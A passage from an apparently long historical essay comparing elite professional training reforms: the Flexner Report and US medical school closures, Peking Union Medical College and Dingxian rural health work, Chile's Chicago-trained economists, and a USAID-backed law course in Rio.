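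The foundation published Flexner's report on 5 June 1910. The figures usually cited, 155 schools visited and 31 to be kept, cover different groups. Andrews counted 170 schools in the report. The figure of 155 seems to leave out three that had already closed and 12 that taught only graduates or specialists, but it includes eight schools in Canada and eight schools of osteopathy, which awarded a different degree. The 31 were all in the United States, so Andrews puts the proposed cut there at from 147 schools to 31, or from 139 to 31 without the schools of osteopathy.

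Even so, one man had judged some 150 schools in about a year and a half. Henry Pritchett, the foundation's president, expected schools to complain that such short visits were unfair. In his introduction to Flexner's report, he answered that an experienced observer could quickly grasp a school's spirit and facilities, and that the foundation had checked each detail against the AMA's inspection records. Using those records probably made the facts more reliable, but it also meant that the report was not a fully independent test of the AMA's ratings.

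Thirteen days after the report came out, the council released its own new grades. Grade A meant acceptable, B meant that a school needed certain improvements, and C meant that it needed complete reorganisation. Andrews compared these grades with Flexner's advice on the same schools, including those in Canada:

| Council's grade | Flexner: keep | Flexner: teach first two years only | Flexner: close |
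|---|---|---|---|
| A, four-year schools | 33 | 4 | 32 |
| A, two-year schools | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Flexner and the council agreed almost completely about the weaker schools. They disagreed about 32 schools that the council had passed and Flexner wanted to close. On this point, a committee of the AMA itself warned that the council had graded leniently. But Flexner's method left more room for prejudice, because he did not use a points system. He recommended closing every women-only school and every homeopathic one, although the council had given an A to 40 per cent of the homeopathic schools.

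Little of this was new to doctors, but the public had not heard it before. Flexner named the schools and described them vividly. In one Chicago dissecting room he found "a putrid corpse" with several limbs hacked off. The morning after the report came out, the *San Francisco Examiner* said on its front page that three-quarters of doctors were quacks.

Pritchett asked only for a minimum of equipment and education, and wrote that nobody expected every city to build a Johns Hopkins at once. But nearly half of the country's medical schools had incomes below $10,000 a year, and laboratories had become expensive, so many schools could not afford even that minimum.

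### How the ratings became law

State licensing had done little to stop weak schools. In 1906, 13 states still licensed people who had never graduated from a medical school. In the others, candidates took a mostly written examination, which they could usually retake. The results did show large differences between schools, with failure rates in 1904 ranging from 0.6 per cent for Harvard graduates to 69.2 per cent for Baltimore University graduates. But a candidate typically needed only an average of 75 per cent, with no minimum in any subject. Andrews mentions a man who passed in Maryland in 1906 with 56 per cent in anatomy.

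In 1910 only a handful of states required some college study before medical school, but by 1920 a large majority did. After 1910, state licensing boards also began to use the AMA's ratings to decide which diplomas to recognise, and 31 states refused to recognise diplomas from schools rated C by 1914.

The second rule gave the opinion of the AMA, a private association, the force of law. A school that ignored the AMA risked losing its students, because few would pay for a diploma that did not lead to a licence. By 1915, 50 of the 95 remaining schools required at least a year of college.

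Moehling and colleagues, however, cite earlier research which found that most schools had adopted four-year courses before their states required them, so some of the laws may have affected only the schools that were slow to change. The new rules also let existing doctors keep their licences however poor their training, so the standard could spread through the profession only as those doctors retired.

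### Rockefeller's money and the full-time rule

Rockefeller founded the General Education Board in 1902 with a gift of a million dollars, and his family eventually gave it more than $180 million. Flexner joined its staff after he finished his report and later directed its medical grants. The board gave American medical schools more than $90 million, though the total varies with the year the count ends. It funded about two dozen schools, and seven of them received roughly two-thirds of the money. Rockefeller money also paid for a Hopkins-style college in Peking.

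The board usually expected a school to raise matching funds and to belong to a university that controlled its teaching. Its most disputed condition was the full-time rule, which required clinical professors to live on a salary and give their time to teaching, research and the hospital's patients. Until then, they had earned much of their income from private patients. They could still see private patients under the rule, but they could not keep the fees. In 1913 the board gave Hopkins $1.5 million to run its departments of medicine, surgery and paediatrics under this rule.

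Osler, who had moved to Oxford in 1905, had already objected in a 1911 letter to the president of Johns Hopkins University. He feared that the rule would produce "clinical prigs" who cared about research and knew little of life outside the laboratory. He thought students also needed teachers who worked among other doctors and knew what patients wanted. Osler had prospered under the old arrangement, earning a large income from private consultations at Hopkins, but by 1911 he had no post there to protect, and his objection was serious. Lewellys Barker, his successor, gave up the chair of medicine rather than his practice. Theodore Janeway accepted the chair on the new terms in 1914 and resigned three years later.

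The General Education Board required medical schools that wanted its money to employ salaried professors without private practices, a contested feature of the newest Hopkins model. There was no good evidence in 1913 that these professors taught better than those with private practices. Harvard turned down a grant because it would not accept the rule, and the board relaxed its terms in the 1920s.

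The grants explain little of the fall in the number of schools. Most of the schools that closed had done so by 1915, before the board made its largest grants, and it never meant to support the weakest ones. Its money mattered more to the leading schools, where it paid for laboratories, teaching hospitals and professorships that fees could not have supported. Many of the people who filled those posts had trained at Hopkins or under someone who had. In 1920, for example, the board put $5 million towards a new medical school at Rochester, which Welch's pupil Whipple led.

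### How much the report itself did

If the report had transformed American medical education by itself, closures should have risen sharply after June 1910. The AMA's counts, as given by Andrews and by Moehling and colleagues, show a much smaller change:

| Period | Schools at start | Schools at end | Average net loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1909 | 162 | 140 | 7 |
| 1909–1911 | 140 | 122 | 9 |
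| 1911–1915 | 122 | 95 | 7 |
| 1915–1923 | 95 | about 80 | 2 |

Just over a quarter of the total fall came before 1909. The acceleration looks slightly larger as a share of the remaining schools, with the annual rate of decline rising from just under 5 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent. The schools left by 1911 were presumably stronger than those that closed first, so it may have taken more pressure to close them. But the states were tightening their rules in the same years, and these counts cannot show how much of the faster pace was due to Flexner.

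Sociologists who modelled the failures of individual schools found that bad verdicts from the AMA and from Flexner, state regulation and the school's own characteristics all contributed. They rejected the common claim that schools failed largely because they ran out of money. They also saw signs in the AMA's ratings, though not in Flexner's recommendations, that the association was trying to protect the standing of existing doctors by keeping others out. Economists have long suspected that regulation limits entry to medicine and gives physicians market power, a belief that goes back at least 80 years according to *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026).

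Andrews tested whether bad publicity drove out doctors who were already practising. He used medical directories from 1903 to 1914 to follow doctors in New York State outside New York City. Among doctors from the schools Flexner wanted closed, he compared those who had arrived in a town within the previous two years with those who had been there longer. After the report, the newcomers were about three times as likely to move away or retire. He detected no effect on the established doctors.

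The effect on newcomers came entirely from those whose schools the council had graded A. This makes sense if the report mattered mainly where patients learned something from it that they could not have guessed. But doctors who had been in town for more than two years were apparently safe, even after a front-page scandal. Their patients knew them, and most had probably never asked where they trained. Publicity was therefore a weak way to enforce standards on doctors who already had a reputation, and the licensing laws also exempted them.

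Flexner's judgement that schools would not reform without legislation fits this evidence. His report probably sped up closures already under way, and it made stricter laws easier to pass. It is much harder to argue that the ratings and laws would have failed without the report.

### Did patients benefit?

Closing schools reduced the number of doctors, and many towns had no other medical care. In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied every county in the United States between 1900 and 1930 to try to find out whether people were better off with fewer doctors.

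The researchers gave each county an exposure score based on how far it was from the schools that closed, how many graduates those schools had produced, and when they closed. A county near a large school that closed in 1908 had a higher score, and had it earlier, than a county near a tiny school that closed in 1914. The researchers then tested whether outcomes changed more in counties where exposure rose more.

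An earlier version of the study, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), measured a county's exposure as the share of the country's medical graduates, as of 1901–1904, who came from schools that were within 200 miles of the county and later closed. About 90 per cent of graduates settled within that distance of their school. Each percentage point of exposure was associated with a fall of about 0.6 per cent in doctors per head. The average county had an exposure of 3.8 points, which implies a fall of about 2.3 per cent (3.8 × 0.6).

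The 2025 version extended the distance to 300 miles and found larger effects. Closures reduced the number of physicians per head by 4 per cent, even though some doctors moved into the affected areas and others put off retirement. Infant mortality fell by 8 per cent and non-infant mortality by 4 per cent. Clay and colleagues suggest that losing poorly trained doctors may have saved lives.

An 8 per cent fall in infant deaths is a lot to attribute to a 4 per cent fall in the number of doctors. It could be right if the missing doctors were unusually dangerous, or if their replacements were much better. But the method depends on the assumption that counties near closing schools would otherwise have followed the same path as counties further away. Most closures were in large cities, at a time when cities were also cleaning up their water and sewage. If nearby counties made these improvements sooner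 than remote ones, the improvements could account for some of the benefit. The 2023 version adjusted for county characteristics, and its result for doctors held when the researchers dropped counties within 50 miles of a closure. These checks make the problem less likely but do not rule it out.

The design also cannot isolate the effect of the Flexner Report, because it counts a closure the same way whether the cause was the report, an AMA rating, a state law or a lack of money. It cannot fully separate the loss of bad doctors from other changes that came with the closures, either. In the 2023 results, for example, the number of nurses with little formal training grew faster in the affected counties, while the number of professional nurses grew more slowly. County averages could also hide harm to people who lost the only doctor willing to treat them.

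### Black medical schools

Seven of the schools in Flexner's report trained mainly Black students. The council gave an A to Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville, a B to one other school and a C to the remaining four. Flexner also wanted to keep only Howard and Meharry, and by 1923 the other five had closed.

Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated how many doctors those five schools might have trained by 2019 if they had stayed open and grown. The schools had been small, each averaging between about three and 11 graduates a year. In the slower of two scenarios, each school added 0.9 graduates a year until it reached 100, and the five together would have trained 27,773 more people. In the faster one, based on the growth of the Morehouse School of Medicine after 1985, they would have trained 35,315 more. The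 estimates fall to 10,587 and 13,403 if they include only the two schools still operating in 1912.

These numbers are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues took the rate of 0.9 from the combined total for Howard and Meharry, which rose from about 100 graduates in 1930 to 181 in 2019, but applied it to each closed school separately. If each school had grown at half that rate, the slower scenario would give about 15,000 graduates instead of nearly 28,000. Some of those graduates would also not have been Black. Campbell and colleagues assumed that 71 per cent of the additional graduates in 2019 would be, which gave 355 more Black graduates that year, an increase of 29 per cent.

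Even the lower figures assume that the schools could have found the money to expand. Their enrolment had started to fall by 1906, after the association of medical colleges began to require a four-year high school diploma, which few Black students in the segregated South could earn. Flexner therefore cannot have caused the whole decline. But a reformer could have responded to the poverty of these schools by paying to improve them. The country instead left almost all training of Black doctors to Howard and Meharry. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, Howard trained about half of the country's Black physicians and Meharry another 40 per cent, because most other schools admitted few Black students or none. As late as 1968, only 2 per cent of medical students were Black. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) notes that Black men made up 2.7 per cent of American physicians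 in 1940 and 2.6 per cent in 2018.

By 1900 women made up more than a tenth of practising physicians in some cities, but their share of the profession then fell, as *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) describes. Women-only schools closed, and men took a larger share of the places at other schools as these raised their requirements and admitted fewer students.

### Rural doctors

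In the first two decades of the twentieth century, the chance that a new medical graduate would settle in a rural area fell by 40 per cent. Moehling and colleagues used AMA directories from 1909 to 1921 to find out how much of the decline was due to the new kind of training. They studied California, Mississippi, New York and North Carolina, and counted any place with fewer than 10,000 people as rural.

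Doctors of every kind were moving to cities, but graduates of stricter schools were more likely to do so. In 1909, new doctors whose schools required some college were 20.6 percentage points more likely than other new doctors to settle in a larger town or city. By 1921 the gap had shrunk to 2.9 points, largely because many more schools had adopted the requirement.

The stricter schools might have changed what their students wanted, since a doctor who had learned to rely on laboratories and specialists would miss them in a village. Or they might have admitted fewer people from villages, a selection effect. Moehling and colleagues could not separate the two explanations for most of their data, but in North Carolina they could match doctors to their birthplaces. Doctors born in rural areas were about 45 percentage points more likely to practise in one, while stricter training had the opposite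 effect, half as large. Entry rules that kept out rural applicants would therefore have reduced the number of country doctors even if the training did not change where students wanted to work.

Pritchett had dismissed the argument that cheap schools served the "poor boy" as an excuse for bad schools. He was right that the argument suited the schools' owners, but it could still have been true. State politicians seem to have seen the danger of closing such schools. Flexner's plan would have left 20 states without a medical school, according to *Quality of life returns from basic research*, and legislatures stepped in to keep at least one in almost every state. More than 70 schools survived, over twice as many as Flexner wanted.

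### What training alone would have achieved

The best evidence is that the Hopkins entry standard had spread very little before the pressure became strong. In 1909, 16 years after Hopkins opened, only 2.6 per cent of new doctors in the four states that Moehling and colleagues studied came from schools that required any college, and nearly all of those doctors had attended Harvard or Hopkins. In 1921 the share was 61 per cent. The four states do not include Maryland, where many Hopkins graduates must have stayed, so the first figure may be somewhat too low. Several schools had also decided to raise their requirements before Flexner's report. But American medical schools produced about 4,500 new doctors in 1909 alone, so the graduates of one small school, however influential, could hardly have caused such a rapid change by teaching.

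Legal education is a rough comparison. From the 1870s Harvard Law School changed how other university law schools taught, partly by training their professors, but cheap evening schools kept growing. In New York, reformers achieved much less in legal education than in medical education between 1890 and 1930. Law schools did not need costly laboratories, and legal reformers had no association as strong as the AMA. The Carnegie Foundation commissioned a report on law schools too, but its author, Alfred Reed, accepted in 1921 that different kinds of school would continue to train different kinds of lawyer.

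Without school ratings, foundation money and licensing laws, American medicine would probably have divided in a similar way for a generation or more. Some university schools would have come close to the Hopkins standard and supplied the cities with specialists and professors. Cheaper schools would have kept training most general practitioners, though the cost of laboratories would have closed some of them. More Black and rural communities would have had a doctor nearby, though often a poorly trained one, and if Clay and colleagues are right, more children in those communities might have died.

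Reformers who forced medical schools to change still needed a model for those schools to copy. The council and Flexner could tell a failing school what it lacked because they had seen a better one, and the General Education Board could fill its new professorships because Hopkins and a few other universities had trained people for them. If Hopkins had never opened, Harvard or Michigan might have served as the model, though probably with a lower standard for entry.

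## Peking Union Medical College

The college that the Rockefeller Foundation built in Peking, now Beijing, was a harder test of the Hopkins model. The United States already had well over a hundred medical schools for reformers to improve or close, and state boards that could refuse a licence, while China had neither. *Two Modern Schools and Hospitals* (1921), a London journal article, attributed China's lack of progress in scientific medicine to the absence of medical colleges, hospitals and government rules on practice. Missionary doctors had opened hospitals and small schools in several cities, but no outside body could hold them to a common standard.

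### One expensive school

The Foundation sent a commission to study Chinese medicine in 1914 and set up the China Medical Board later that year. In 1915 the Board took over a college that several missions had run in Peking since 1906. It spent most of its money on rebuilding this college, with research laboratories and a teaching hospital, rather than dividing the money among many mission schools. Welch and Simon Flexner toured China in 1915 as advisers. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Flexner meant the college to be a Johns Hopkins for China.

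The advisers reasoned that no foreign donor could train enough doctors for a population of more than 400 million. They thought a few people trained to the best American standard could staff other schools and study the diseases common in China. A cheaper school would, in their view, train more doctors but leave the country dependent on foreign teachers.

The China Medical Board's *X-Ray Technology at Peking Union Medical College, 1921-1928* explains that the college taught in English because its first professors would come from North America and Europe. The Board found many of them through American universities that already had Rockefeller money. At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, it approached Robert Terry, whose full-time post had been endowed with Rockefeller money. Terry recommended a younger anatomist, Paul Stevenson, according to Becker Medical Library's *Bodies and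 Bones*.

Many missionary doctors wanted to teach in Chinese and train more students. The medical school of Shantung Christian University in Tsinan did so, and the Board paid it to take over students whom the Peking college had been teaching in Chinese. Teaching in English gave students direct access to new research, and few medical textbooks existed in Chinese. But graduates who went on to teach in provincial schools had to translate what they had learned, which probably slowed their teaching.

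The language rule also limited the college largely to people who had attended English-language mission schools or studied abroad, as the China Medical Board acknowledges. Most of those schools were in cities, so many students had probably never lived in a village. Selecting such students could have kept graduates out of the countryside whatever the college taught them, much as stricter entry rules did in North Carolina.

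### A few hundred graduates

The Foundation put about $45 million into the college, its largest single project outside the United States. The first medical class, in 1924, had only three graduates. By 1943 the medical course had produced 313, or about 16 a year, including some who finished elsewhere after the Japanese army closed the college in early 1942.

Later classes were probably larger than the average. C. C. Ch'en, in *The Rural Public Health Experiment in Ting Hsien, China*, a report on the project he ran after graduating from the college in 1929, counted 14 of its third-year students among his visitors in 1934. His reports for the next two years give 22 and 27. (His name is now usually spelled Chen, and Ting Hsien is now Dingxian.)

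Dividing $45 million by 313 gives about $144,000 per medical graduate. This overstates the cost of teaching, because the money also supported a hospital, a nursing school and research. But even a quarter of it would be $36,000, and when Abraham Flexner inspected American medical schools, nearly half of them had annual incomes of less than a third of that.

The students learned even elementary subjects from active researchers, and they saw patients in a hospital that mostly admitted people whose diseases interested the staff. This training was excellent preparation for research but less clearly suited to general practice, where most patients have ordinary complaints.

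Some of the college's teaching reached working doctors directly. Paul Hodges, who ran the X-ray department, designed inexpensive portable machines that Chinese workshops could build with a few imported parts. Students in his X-ray school made transformers for mission hospitals, and the machines spread to hospitals and universities around the country. The college also ran short courses for surgeons in 1923 and 1924, but Columbia University's *Peking Union Medical College Postgraduate Course Surgery Notes, 1923-1924* lists 31 attendees, only eight of them Chinese. The others were Western surgeons working in China.

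The China Medical Board reports that graduates quickly moved into senior and teaching posts, but it does not give the share who did, so its claim cannot be compared with the counts of Halsted's residents. Mary Brown Bullock's *An American Transplant* (1980), the main historical study, also describes graduates as leaders in public health and medical education. Individual careers fit this account. Chung Huei-lan, who graduated in 1929, became a leading researcher on tropical disease. His classmate Lin Qiaozhi led obstetrics at the college's hospital, and Zhu Futang, who graduated in 1927, founded the children's hospital in Beijing.

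Staff members also took the college's methods elsewhere. J. Heng Liu, who had run its hospital, went on to head the Nationalist government's health administration. Chung Un Lee left Peking in 1937 for Guiyang in the south-west, where the government was planning a medical college for students displaced by the war. *Chung Un Lee*, a short biography, describes his nine years as its president.

China would have had a Western-trained medical elite even without the college. Foster (2019), in *Transferring Western Medical Professional Institutions to China*, shows that Chinese doctors with Western training formed their own organisation in the 1910s, before the college had any graduates. They took over the leadership of the profession in 1932, when the foreign and Chinese medical associations merged. Many other Chinese doctors had trained in Japan, where the government had been sending students since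 1896. The college did not create the profession's leadership, but it raised the level of training at the top and supplied many of the profession's professors.

The college was also slow to replace its foreign staff. The founders had hoped for an entirely Chinese staff within a generation, but it took two. The X-ray department moved faster. Hodges picked out Hsieh Chih-kuang early, the Board paid for him to study in the United States, and Hsieh ran the department for twenty years from 1928.

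### Doctors whom villages could not afford

Critics complained that graduates clustered in cities and academic posts while most Chinese people had no trained doctor. In 1949 the country had about 40,000 doctors, most of them in cities, for nearly 540 million people, according to *The political economy of healthcare reform in China*. That is one doctor for every 13,500 people. Even if all 313 of the college's graduates had still been working, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of these doctors. They could have made a large difference in the countryside only by training or organising others.

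In the early 1930s Selskar Gunn, a vice-president of the Rockefeller Foundation, came to doubt that the college was the best use of the foundation's money in China. He persuaded the trustees to pay for a programme of rural reconstruction from 1935. The most important critic within the college was John B. Grant, its professor of public health, who was the son of a Canadian missionary in China and had studied public health at Johns Hopkins. He thought a medical school should take responsibility for the health of a whole community, including people who never came to its hospital. In 1925 he opened a health station in one ward of the city, where students followed patients to their homes and schools and worked on vaccination, sanitation and the recording of deaths.

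Ch'en had been Grant's pupil. In the 1930s he ran the Mass Education Movement's health work in Dingxian, a farming county of some 400,000 people about 130 miles from Peking. The Movement was a Chinese organisation that taught villagers to read, and the Milbank Memorial Fund, an American foundation, helped pay for its health work in the county. A survey in 1930 had found no medical facilities in 220 of the county's 472 villages. Most of the rest had only a self-taught practitioner who sold the drugs he prescribed. Nearly 30 per cent of people who died had received no medical attention.

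In *Public Health in Rural Reconstruction at Ting Hsien*, Ch'en wrote that graduates of the best schools were "beyond the economic reach of rural communities". An average village of 700 people could spend at most 150 Chinese dollars (about US$45) a year on medicine. He therefore worked out what such a village could afford before deciding who should do each task.

The lowest tier was a village health worker, chosen from the former pupils of the Movement's literacy school. He trained for ten days at a nearby health station, and the village paid for his lunch. He then vaccinated his neighbours against smallpox, recorded births and deaths, rebuilt his own well as an example, and treated minor complaints from a box of ten safe drugs. He sent everyone else to the station. Its doctor checked his work every week, and Ch'en considered this supervision the most valuable part of the training. The station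 doctor also held a daily clinic and could refer patients to the county health centre, which had a small hospital and a laboratory. The centre also held a weekly conference for all the station doctors.

Ch'en's report for 1934 gives the cost of each tier in Chinese money:

| Tier | Staff or facilities | People served | Cost per year | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | One lay worker | 1,000 | $16.50 | 1.65 cents |
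| Subdistrict station | A doctor and a dresser, sometimes a nurse | 30,000 | $970 | 3.23 cents |
| County health centre | 45-bed hospital and laboratory | 500,000 | $21,000 | 4.20 cents |
| All three | | | | 9.08 cents |

The total was a little under three American cents per person, less than a third of the 30 Chinese cents that people in the county already spent on medicine. This calculation divides the cost of the health centre among 500,000 people, but the county had only about 400,000, which would have raised the total to slightly over 10 Chinese cents. The total is also for a complete system, which Dingxian did not yet have. It had village workers in only about 80 villages in 1934, and 151 workers by 1936.

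At Ch'en's price, the $45 million that went to the college would have paid for such a system across the China of 1949 for about three years. But the system would have needed 18,000 station doctors, one for every 30,000 people, and the college would have taken more than a thousand years to train that many. The country's 40,000 doctors were enough in number, but few of them were willing or prepared to work in a village.

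In 1934, all but one of Dingxian's station doctors came from the provincial medical school at Paotingfu, and none had graduated from Peking Union. Ch'en wrote in *The Development of Systematic Training in Rural Public Health Work in China* that the provincial schools taught so poorly that he could not fully rely on their graduates even for basic cleanliness and simple diagnosis. He had them work under supervision in his hospital and, in 1935, began a two-year course for four of them. He would have found few candidates if he had required training to the standard of Peking Union, his own college.

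### What Dingxian achieved

The best evidence that the system worked comes from smallpox. Neighbouring counties had epidemics in 1933 and 1934, while Dingxian stayed largely free of the disease. By 1936 its staff were vaccinating one-seventh of the population a year at 2.2 cents each. Village workers also gave 200,755 minor treatments that year, mostly for skin and eye infections. Ch'en's staff judged over 95 per cent of the workers' treatments correct in 1933, though they were assessing their own programme.

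Its effect on the overall death rate is much less clear. In the area with the longest records, the rate rose from 18 per 1,000 in 1934 to 36 in 1935, when there were outbreaks of scarlet fever and dysentery, which vaccinators could do little about.

Ch'en also failed to make childbirth safer at a price the county could afford. In 1933 he reported that 27 retrained village midwives had delivered 428 babies without a maternal death. A year later he thought that at most three of the 40 he had trained were working honestly without special supervision. By 1935 he had given up on retraining them, since he could not change their lifelong habits or supervise births that came without warning. Unlike vaccination, which had needed one simple skill that a supervisor could check afterwards, midwifery depended on judgement and cleanliness during the birth itself.

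Dingxian influenced other places before the war. By the end of 1936 several of Ch'en's assistants had moved into county and provincial health posts, all with larger budgets than his. In *Ting Hsien and the Public Health Movement in China*, Ch'en reported that 52 of the 63 counties in Kiangsu Province had started some kind of health organisation, but he did not say how many were actually operating.

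The college sent its own students to Dingxian, mostly for three-day visits. Three chose to work there longer in 1934, and one of them went into public health. War with Japan broke out in July 1937 and disrupted the work.

### Leaders and everyday practice

The college reopened in 1947 with Lee as its first Chinese president. The Communist government nationalised it in 1951, which ended American control, and stopped it from admitting new medical students in 1953. Medical teaching resumed in 1959 with an eight-year course, stopped again during the Cultural Revolution, and resumed in 1979. The hospital survived, and so did the idea of training very few people very thoroughly. Peking Union Medical College Hospital's *Graduates* (2025) still describes its training as "highly selective, elite-focused".

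By that measure the Hopkins model succeeded in China. The college's training lineage was strong enough to restart twice, and its graduates held senior posts under a government hostile to the college's founders. Everyday practice changed separately from the college. From the early 1950s the new government gave rural health workers three to six months of training and sent them to village clinics. It also built a network of county, township and village services. *Extending access to essential services against constraints* (Feng, Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) credits that network with part of the improvement in rural care. By 1970 about a million "barefoot doctors", villagers with brief medical training, were at work, according to *Communicable disease control in China*.

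Xiaoping Fang found in *Barefoot Doctors and Western Medicine in China* (2012) that barefoot doctors introduced Western medicine to the villages, although official propaganda presented them as champions of traditional Chinese medicine. Scientific medicine therefore reached most of the population through people with a few months' training, during years when the college was admitting no medical students. Some of the college's graduates helped. Huang Jiasi, a surgeon who graduated in 1933, led a medical team to rural Hunan in 1965 and trained village health workers there. But he went after Mao Zedong had ordered doctors to turn their attention to the countryside, and only the state could pay for such work everywhere.

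The three tiers of the state system closely resemble Dingxian's, and the publisher of Ch'en's memoir, *Medicine in Rural China*, credits the principles he tested there with much of the later improvement in the country's health. The resemblance is weak evidence for that claim, because Ch'en had matched his tiers to the village, subdistrict and county, which were already the units of rural government. Later planners could have arrived at the same arrangement independently.

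## Chilean economists and Brazilian law teachers

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States government paid for two attempts to change a profession in South America by training a few of its members. One sent Chilean economics students to the University of Chicago, and the other taught lawyers in Rio de Janeiro using methods partly from American law schools. Within twenty years the Chileans were running their country's economy. The Brazilian course closed after about seven years, and the reform of law teaching stalled.

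A military dictatorship gave the Chileans their chance, but dictatorship alone cannot explain the difference between the two cases. The Brazilian law course ran entirely under military rule, which had begun in 1964, before the course opened. The Chileans worked under elected governments for their first 17 years.

### The agreement with Chicago

In the early 1950s most Chilean economists believed that a poor country should build its own industries behind high tariffs, with a strong state in charge. Many businessmen and right-wing politicians agreed. A United Nations commission in Santiago promoted these ideas across Latin America, and some American politicians saw them as a threat. In a critical essay for the online magazine ProMarket, the Chilean journalist Daniel Matamala quotes an American ambassador who called the University of Chile's economics school, then the country's most important,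 "a communist nest".

Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys* traces the programme to talks in 1953 between Albion Patterson, who represented the American aid agency in Chile, and Theodore Schultz, who headed the economics department at Chicago. They chose the Catholic University in Santiago as the Chilean partner. The two universities reached an agreement in 1955, Chicago professors arrived in March 1956, and the first Chilean students left for Chicago that September. José Pinera (2003), in *How Chile Was Saved*, dates the three-year agreement to 1956 and says the universities renewed it twice, for a total of nine years.

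According to Inkstick, Schultz had received $875,000 in grants from the American government. Matamala counts 26 Chileans who studied at Chicago between 1956 and 1964. If the whole sum went to this project, it came to about $34,000 a student, though it would also have had to cover the professors who went to Santiago. Counts that include later students reach about a hundred by 1970. The Ford Foundation, a private American grant-maker, also supported study abroad.

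In Chicago, the Chileans spent years learning to apply economics that they could have read at home. The economist Arnold Harberger was their teacher and personal guide, and they got to know one another. Several of them later insisted that they had learned a science and not a political programme. The fullest history of the group is *Pinochet's Economists* (1995) by Juan Gabriel Valdés, who later became Chile's foreign minister. He writes that they came home with "a sense of mission" to bring science and modern ideas to their society.

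Selection probably explains some of their politics. Matamala describes the Catholic University as the stronghold of the conservative elite, so many of its students may have leaned to the right before they met Harberger. Chicago did not turn every student into a free-market reformer. Ricardo Ffrench-Davis went from the Catholic University to Chicago in the 1960s and earned a doctorate, but he belonged to the centrist Christian Democratic Party and became a critic of the dictatorship's economic policies.

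The returning graduates soon took over the Catholic University's economics school, where they could teach what they had learned to new students every year, whether or not any politician listened to them. Their training thus reached people who never studied in Chicago. Pinera, who later became a minister in the dictatorship, took his first degree at the Catholic University in 1970 and then went to Harvard, yet he calls himself a "Chicago Boy", the Chilean name for the whole group.

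### El Ladrillo and the dictatorship

The Hoover Institution, an American research centre sympathetic to the reformers, points out that between 1958 and 1973 Chileans elected a conservative government, then a Christian Democratic and then a Marxist one. None adopted the Chicago economists' programme. The group found support in business instead. Agustín Edwards, who owned the newspaper *El Mercurio* and one of the country's largest business groups, financed a research centre where they could work together on policy.

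After the Marxist candidate Salvador Allende won the 1970 election, the economists began writing a plan for a different government. The plan, known as *El Ladrillo* ("The Brick"), was a collection of policy papers on subjects such as foreign trade, prices and taxation. They finished it a few weeks before the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Rolf Lüders, a Chicago graduate who later ran the finance ministry, said that the military could not have carried out the coup without such a programme. The document was not public until a Chilean research centre published it in 1992.

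The new rulers, led by General Augusto Pinochet, took about a year and a half to give the group control of economic policy. Milton Friedman, the most famous of the Chicago economists, visited Chile in March 1975 and November 1981 (Edwards and Montes, 2022, *Milton Friedman in Chile*). On the first visit he told Pinochet that only "shock treatment" would bring down the very high inflation. Sergio de Castro, the group's leader and a co-author of *El Ladrillo*, became economy minister in April 1975 and finance minister at the end of 1976. Friedman's visit may have helped de Castro, but the group had written its plan well before it. The encyclopedia article *Chicago Boys* also lists Pablo Baraona, Miguel Kast and Lüders among the ministers, along with many other Chicago-trained economists in the government.

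The Chilean economists cut public spending sharply, freed prices and sold most state companies. They lowered import duties from as high as 94 per cent to a uniform 10 per cent. Later reforms moved pensions and much of health care and schooling to private providers.

Both sides can find support in the economic record. Matamala attributes the 12.9 per cent fall in output in 1975 to the spending cuts, although a world recession hit Chile at the same time. When a debt crisis struck in the early 1980s, the economists argued that the government should do nothing and let the economy adjust. Output fell by about 15 per cent and unemployment passed 30 per cent. Pinochet dismissed de Castro in April 1982 and eventually turned to more pragmatic free-market ministers. Over the whole dictatorship, growth averaged 2.9 per cent a year.

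Elected governments returned in 1990. They kept the open economy and the independent central bank but raised some taxes to pay for social programmes, and growth averaged 7.1 per cent a year until 1998. Matamala accepts part of the admirers' argument that the reforms of the 1970s made this growth possible, but he points out that the best years came under democracy and that Chile remained one of the most unequal countries in the world.

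These figures cannot show whether Chicago trained its students well, because they depend on copper prices, world interest rates, and the decisions of generals and, later, elected politicians. Valdés, whom one academic reviewer called "deeply critical" of the Chicago School, argues that the economists' sense of mission and Pinochet's authoritarian rule together transformed the economy. This seems right, because the economists held their convictions throughout the 1960s but could not put them into practice.

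The programme probably made the reforms faster and more radical than they would otherwise have been. Without it, the generals might well have found free-market advisers elsewhere. But traditional Chilean industry had grown up behind tariffs, and parts of the political right had long defended them. A right-wing dictatorship could easily have kept much of the old system if no group had already agreed on a plan.

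### A law course in Rio

David Trubek, a young graduate of Yale Law School, arrived in Rio in September 1964 as legal adviser to the mission of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In *From Legal Missionary to Critical Scholar* (2021), he recalls that many of the Brazilian lawyers he dealt with frustrated him. He saw law as a way to solve problems, while they seemed to him only to interpret rules. He blamed their education. The head of the mission doubted that legal reform mattered much, but he wanted to keep Trubek and told him to "take a million dollars and see what you can do".

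Trubek found Brazilians who had long wanted to reform legal education. They started from a 1955 lecture by the jurist San Tiago Dantas, who argued that law students should learn to analyse disputes instead of listening to descriptions of rules. Caio Tácito, a senior law professor, led the group. They quickly decided against reforming an existing law school. The professors were comfortable with how they taught, and the military government was wary of any change in law schools, where students had often organised protests. Siqueira, Rodrigues and Zgur (2026) describe the student centre at the law school of Tácito's university as a space of opposition to the dictatorship.

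In 1966 the group created a separate body, the Centro de Estudos e Pesquisas no Ensino do Direito (CEPED), or Centre for Studies and Research on Legal Education. It belonged formally to the state university's law school but worked independently at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a centre for policy research and teaching some distance away. It offered a one-year, full-time course in business and economic law to lawyers with degrees. Half the students came from public bodies and half from private employers. USAID paid for the course, for visits to American law schools and for several American professors. USAID and the Ford Foundation also helped graduates of the course take a further degree in the United States.

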